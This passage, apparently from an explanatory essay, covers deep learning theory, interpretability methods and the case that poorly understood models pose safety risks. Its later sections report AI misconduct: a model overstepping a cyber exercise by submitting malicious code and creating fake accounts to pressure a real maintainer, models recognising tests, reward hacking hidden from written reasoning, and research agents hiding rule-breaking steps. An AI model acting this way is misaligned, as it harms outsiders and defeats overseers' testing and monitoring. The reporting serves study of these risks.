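Jeremy Cohen also co-wrote *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), which makes the most ambitious claim for this kind of work. The fourteen researchers argue that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, which will relate to deep learning as physics relates to engineering. Like Nguyen, they think the obstacle is the complexity of networks. Part of their evidence is that simple cases now have exact solutions, including deep linear networks, the family that Rahimi's stalling example came from. Researchers have proved that sharpness rises during training in these networks, but they have no quantitative explanation for the rise in realistic ones.

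Some of the theory is already useful. The loss of large models falls as a power of their size, their training data and the computation used to train them. If the loss were proportional to N^(−0.1), where N is the number of parameters, every tenfold increase in N would multiply it by about 0.79. Developers can use such a law to forecast the loss of a large model from small ones, although no theory can reliably predict the exponent. Another result shows how to scale the step size with the width of a network, so that developers can tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

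Simon and colleagues cite Rahimi's speech and concede that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science". They list ten open problems, including why Adam beats simpler methods on language models, and expect a theory to solve them within a decade. Their forecast deserves some caution because they work on the theory themselves, but they have said what would count as success. That success would be of limited use to anyone worried about deployed systems, because the researchers prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to guarantees about the worst case, and a doctor can't use a prediction of a model's average loss to identify the patients it will fail.

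Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and a co-author of both edge-of-stability papers, gave a NeurIPS workshop talk titled *Is this really science? A lukewarm defense of alchemy* (Kolter, 2024). His 2021 paper offers evidence for such a defence. One of its networks trained in 329 steps with a step size of 0.16, but would have needed at least 16,622 if the step size had been small enough to meet the textbook condition. Practitioners had found by trial and error that large steps work, and if they had waited for a theory to justify them, training a network like this one would have taken about fifty times as many steps.

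Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, made a similar concession in a comment on evhub's summary of his views, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). He wrote that designing models from principles would need a lot of progress to compete seriously with the prevailing methods. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to the general argument in the same discussion. He wrote that putting things together at random only seems to work well in AI because people don't see all the failed attempts. Shah is right that the published successes exaggerate how well trial and error works, but even a wasteful search can find something that no theory would have suggested.

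One can defend experiments without defending alchemy. The programme of the Institute for Advanced Study's 2019 *Deep Learning* workshop in Princeton began with an introduction to the "Alchemy" controversy. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon then criticised experiments "divorced from falsifiability" and mathematics that readers aren't meant to understand. By contrast, the noise experiment on batch normalization tested the old explanation, and its result could have supported that explanation but did not.

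### Finding features inside a model

None of this work would explain why a model flagged a particular patient. Interpretability researchers try to answer such questions by examining the inside of a trained model. They run it on an input, record its activations (the numbers that its units output), and try to work out what each unit responds to. This sometimes worked in early image models, where researchers found units that detected wheels or cars. But in language models, most units respond to a mix of unrelated things.

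A model can represent more concepts than it has units, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a layer with two units represents three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The first unit then responds to all three concepts, so nobody could interpret it on its own. But if only one concept is present at a time, the values of the two units together identify it.

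Researchers search for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that they train on the model's activations. It converts the activations x into a long list of features f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the list:

f = max(0, Wx + b),  x̂ = Vf + c

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. In the example with two units, if the autoencoder has found the second concept's direction, it needs only one feature of strength 1 to represent that concept. Features that followed the individual units would need strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37, so the penalty favours the concept's own direction.

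Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, or have an AI system do this when there are too many features. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, mentions a feature for hedging or hesitating and another for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million would be 3% at most.

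A name based on examples is only a guess about what the feature does, so researchers test it by strengthening or weakening the feature while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as expected. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. The same researchers have also traced chains of features, called circuits. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Dallas, which activates one for Texas, and this combines with "capital" to produce Austin. If this account is right, replacing the Texas feature with one for California should change the answer to Sacramento.

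An intervention can show that a feature influences the output, but not that the feature's label describes everything it does. The autoencoder also never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and whatever it leaves out remains unexplained. In the 2019 discussion, Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah at OpenAI, proposed a stricter standard, that an interpretable version of a network should be able to replace the original with no loss of accuracy. A list that contains a few per cent of a model's concepts falls far short of that standard.

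### Amodei's aims and the doubts about them

Amodei argues in the essay that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Programmers write the instructions that ordinary software follows, whereas developers of generative AI only set the conditions under which a model grows. Generative AI also differs from steam engines, whose builders knew what each part was for. But the claim is too strong for technology as a whole, as LeCun's example of aspirin shows. Amodei himself compares AI systems to economies and brains, which people understand in principle but not in detail.

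He said Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he would bet on something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He expected such scans to become a key part of how companies test their most capable models before release. But he worried that five to ten years might be too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

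His best evidence that the methods could find real faults was an exercise in which one team deliberately trained a flaw into a model and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Evhub had described such "auditing games" in a 2019 post, and Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, wanted to know how well the auditors did. The exercise is encouraging, but the organisers knew there was a flaw to find. Showing that a method detects most problems in an ordinary model would require knowing how many problems the model has.

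Filan also doubted that anyone could understand powerful systems this way. Olah's team had been inspecting weights and neurons by hand, which Filan didn't expect to scale. Sparse autoencoders and automatic naming have since removed much of that labour, though Anthropic was still finding circuits by hand in 2025. Filan's other example was Go. Players had learned a lot from watching strong programs play, but as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about the game by looking inside one.

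In April 2026, a year after Amodei's essay, Simon and colleagues described interpretability as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. Researchers had no agreed definition of a feature or a mechanism, and nobody had established when the assumptions behind methods like the sparse autoencoder hold, including the assumption that concepts correspond to directions. The field had also split between an ambitious camp that still hoped for a full explanatory theory and a pragmatic camp that mostly wanted interventions for particular cases. The pragmatic aim is easier to reach, but it falls far short of Amodei's scan, which is supposed to find faults that nobody suspected.

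### What a hospital or a regulator could check

D'Amour and colleagues found that a model retrained with a different random seed may behave differently even if it scores the same. A hospital that has validated a diagnostic model may therefore have to repeat its tests if the developer retrains it. A mature science of deep learning might show when retraining preserves what a model has learned, which Simon and colleagues count among their open problems. The hospital would then know whether it had to repeat the tests. Networks trained from different seeds often develop similar internal representations, but whether they look similar depends on the measure researchers choose.

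Researchers might use interpretability to check whether a model has learned something dangerous about asthma, as they could with Caruana's readable pneumonia model. If they found a feature for asthma and weakening it raised the predicted risk, the hospital would have good reason to worry. Finding no such feature would be much weaker evidence that the model was safe, because it might have learned the pattern in a part that their method missed.

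Regulators have the same difficulty, because a clean scan means little until someone has measured how many faults the scan misses. Amodei notes that the law already requires explanations for some decisions, such as those on mortgages, and that this keeps AI models out of them. But he opposes making companies scan their models yet, because it isn't clear what a law should require. For now, he wants governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

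## Why lack of understanding is held to be a safety risk

When a sepsis model misses patients, the hospital can find out and switch it off. Some researchers believe that the same lack of understanding could do far more harm once AI systems act on their own and become more capable than the people supervising them. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers cannot say what goals or rules training has produced in a model.
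2. Tests cover only some of the situations the model will meet.
3. A capable model may act differently in other situations, or recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.
4. Nobody can undo some of the resulting failures.

If all of this is true, trusting such a model is risky even after it has passed every test. Rahimi's complaint about training methods resembles the premise about developers, though he wasn't talking about goals. The other premises go beyond anything he said.

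### What training puts into a model

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, give the most pessimistic version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Albergotti (2025) summarises it in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, they argue that AI companies are building software they don't understand, that one of their models will eventually break free of human control, and that humanity will die out as a result. They want the companies to stop, whereas Rahimi wanted better experiments.

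One of their chapters is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science". The chapter's online page doesn't mention Rahimi, and the comparison to alchemy is so obvious that they could easily have thought of it themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the premise about goals with a comparison to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, but nobody could have predicted from this that humans would enjoy ice cream. They think it is just as hard to predict which goals gradient descent will give a model. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They therefore think training is more like an upbringing, in which a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very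 probably condemn it too.

Barnett and his co-authors, who founded the AI company Mechanize, are probably right that evolution is a poor guide to how far a model's goals will stray from what its developers intended. But children with similar upbringings still turn out differently, and the safety concern requires only that developers can't tell which goals a model has learned, which they can't yet do even with interpretability methods.

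Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat*, without appealing to evolution, that tests cannot give assurance that a widely used general system is safe. Developers align models mostly by choosing training data, such as examples of good answers or people's ratings of answers. Two networks can do equally well on these data but compute their outputs differently, and so behave differently in new situations. D'Amour and colleagues had already found such differences between copies of an eye-disease model. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add a reason why training might favour the wrong solution.

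The reason comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning that Sumio Watanabe developed. Suppose that training could settle on either of two solutions. The intended one handles every exception correctly. The shortcut ignores some rare exceptions, so its average loss is higher by a, but it is simpler by c on the theory's measure of complexity. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the shortcut is roughly

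c ln n − an

so the shortcut wins as long as n/ln n is less than c/a. With c = 5 and a = 0.01, it wins until about 4,200 examples. If the exceptions are ten times rarer, so that a = 0.001, it wins until about 54,500 examples, or thirteen times as many.

The formula describes Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible parameter settings by how well they explain the data, but real networks learn by gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which gradient descent also approached a simple solution first and a complex one later. But there the simple solution generalised, while the complex one memorised its training examples. A preference for simplicity can therefore make a model better or worse. It is still a guess that shortcuts are usually simpler than the behaviour developers intend.

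### When a model may recognise the test

A system's clean test record gives a statistical bound on how often it will fail, but that bound doesn't hold against an adversary who looks for its weak spots. Cryptography illustrates the problem well. Boaz Barak compared early cryptography to alchemy in a post on Windows on Theory, though he didn't discuss adversaries there.

Anyone with pencil and paper can break a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, by counting the letters in a long message and guessing that the most common one stands for E. But someone who tested the cipher by trying keys might well decide that it was safe, because it has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, and trying them all at a billion a second would take almost 13 billion years. Since Shannon, theorists have defined precisely what an attacker must not be able to do, though confidence in practical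 ciphers still rests partly on nobody having broken them.

A model that recognised tests would pose a similar problem, because its failures would occur outside them. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) describes the extreme case, a model that pretends to be aligned during training and misbehaves afterwards. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage in tests of whether four leading models would undermine safety research. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that ran the tests, warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success, and that its tests could miss this.

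A few months later, one of the institute's tests went wrong. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

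Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident with a simulated internet. They restarted the model just before it submitted the code and edited its summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. About four of these were enough that, when asked directly, the model said more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But its answers were a poor guide to its actions, since it went on attacking in every replay, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 replays.

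Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Among three newer Claude models, Opus 5 tried in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models also raised the possibility that someone was testing their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

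Two different models could get the same low score. Suppose one attacks in 0.6% of runs whether or not it suspects a test, while another attacks in 60% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If the second model suspects a test 99% of the time, it also scores 0.6%, but it attacks a hundred times as often as the first when it doesn't suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer Claude models were better aligned or just better at recognising tests.

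Suspicion of being tested can also raise the score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning described its tool results as fabricated. It might act differently in a situation that appeared to involve real people.

These figures for suspicion come from the reasoning that models write before they act. Google found a way this evidence can become unreliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task.

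According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, there were 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Someone relying on the written reasoning would have found 89 at first and 80 later, and would have thought the model was improving, even though the hacks they missed had risen from 11 to 46.

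In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Developers can still learn a lot from a model's written reasoning, but much less once they have trained the model to make that reasoning look good.

Even without such a penalty, the reasoning can be misleading. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, on evidence as weak as the presence of a project file for AI coding assistants, even though many human programmers use these assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a monitor looking for bad intentions could miss an attack when the model's reasoning has led it to conclude that the attack is harmless.

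### Failures that nobody can undo

LeCun used the steam engine to show that invention can come before theory. In Hoogland's account of the same history, engineers improved steam engines by tinkering and ran them at higher and higher pressures, and in 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A House of Commons committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. The theory of heat came decades later. Hoogland compares today's guardrails to the safety valves, and tests for dangerous capabilities to the pressure tests. He thinks that tests alone will eventually not be enough.

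This history supports LeCun nearly as well as it supports Hoogland, because engineers could apply the committee's practical remedies without a theory of heat. It also contains no unrecoverable failure. The explosion killed people, but Parliament could investigate it and make later boilers safer. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer a better example, nuclear power plants, which they believe could not run safely without a deep knowledge of physics.

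Yudkowsky and Soares warn of a failure that would leave nobody alive to investigate it. They argue that engineers must align an AI system while it is still too weak to kill everyone, and that their methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues object that there is no reason to expect a sudden jump from the weaker system to the stronger one. They compare AI systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and argue that AI systems will also go through a long period of having some power. They say developers can find and correct problems during that period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

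Gradual progress makes a single fatal mistake less likely, but developers can improve a system step by step only if they can tell whether each correction worked. The July incident was the kind of early, recoverable failure that Barnett and colleagues count on, and later Claude models attacked less in tests. Järviniemi and colleagues still could not tell whether the underlying problem had gone away. Slow progress gives developers more time to find out, though more tests of the same kind won't settle it if the models recognise that they are being tested.

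### The charge that nobody can test the argument

Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and analogies instead of evidence. In their view, a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". If even a friendly model may be hiding its motives, no observation can count against the theory. They compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which nobody should believe without specific evidence. Albergotti, who thinks extinction very unlikely, also found no way to disprove Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

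The charge is fair against a confident prediction of extinction. UK AISI reasonably says that its tests might miss a careful saboteur, but a believer could use the same argument to explain away any clean result. The cookie comparison, like LeCun's taxi driver, is less convincing because people know far more about what another person is likely to do than about what a neural network is likely to do.

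The more modest premises can be tested without relying on an analogy, and the results from 2026 support some of them. A model's answers about right and wrong did not predict what it did, and a low attack rate did not show whether a newer model was safe.

The evidence on motives fits Barnett and colleagues' view better. They expect future risks to resemble known faults such as reward hacking, and Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was probably too intent on finishing its task rather than pursuing some alien goal. Serious failures also seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts, mostly from the company's own tests and training. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems, and no others as severe. But most of the models in those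 transcripts had no internet access, so they could not have done the same.

### Whether to wait for a theory

Someone who accepts the safety argument may still doubt that theory is the remedy. In online discussions of alignment, people have used LeCun's streetlight comparison to criticise researchers who want a theory first, arguing that they may study whatever fits their existing ideas and learn little about the systems that companies build. Barak had defended looking under the streetlight in 2018, on the grounds that it makes sense to begin where the light is good and work outwards if the aim is to understand the terrain and not just to find the keys. This is a sound defence of theory as research, but it doesn't show that the theory will be ready before the systems that need it are built.

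Soares worries that the safety research would bring dangerous systems closer if it succeeded. He expects the inside of a neural network to be a mess, and he argues that whatever lets researchers untangle it well enough to control its aims would also help them make it more capable. Deep learning theory fits his prediction so far, since developers already use it to forecast the performance of large models and choose their training settings.

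Caruana's pneumonia model is a counterexample. If doctors removed the asthma pattern, the model would be safer for deciding whom to admit, but slightly less accurate on the hospitals' own records. Knowing where a model goes wrong can be enough to make it safer, and it takes much less understanding than redesigning the model.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that trial and error can also reduce some alignment failures without any theory. They had AI agents work on ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small language model with a few billion parameters. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again.

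The score was the share of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one that the method closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would get 53% on an ordinary average, but zero on a geometric mean. An agent therefore couldn't score well if it ignored a benchmark.

For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which the humans proposed any. The comparison favored the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test it, while the agents' result was the best of about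 150 scored attempts.

This is good evidence for LeCun's view that people can fix problems before they have a theory. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, and they distinguish these from tasks in which flawed human judgement would let errors through. A benchmark for deception would also be much less useful for testing a model that could recognise it. Monitors caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance, and some hid a step they knew would break the rules.
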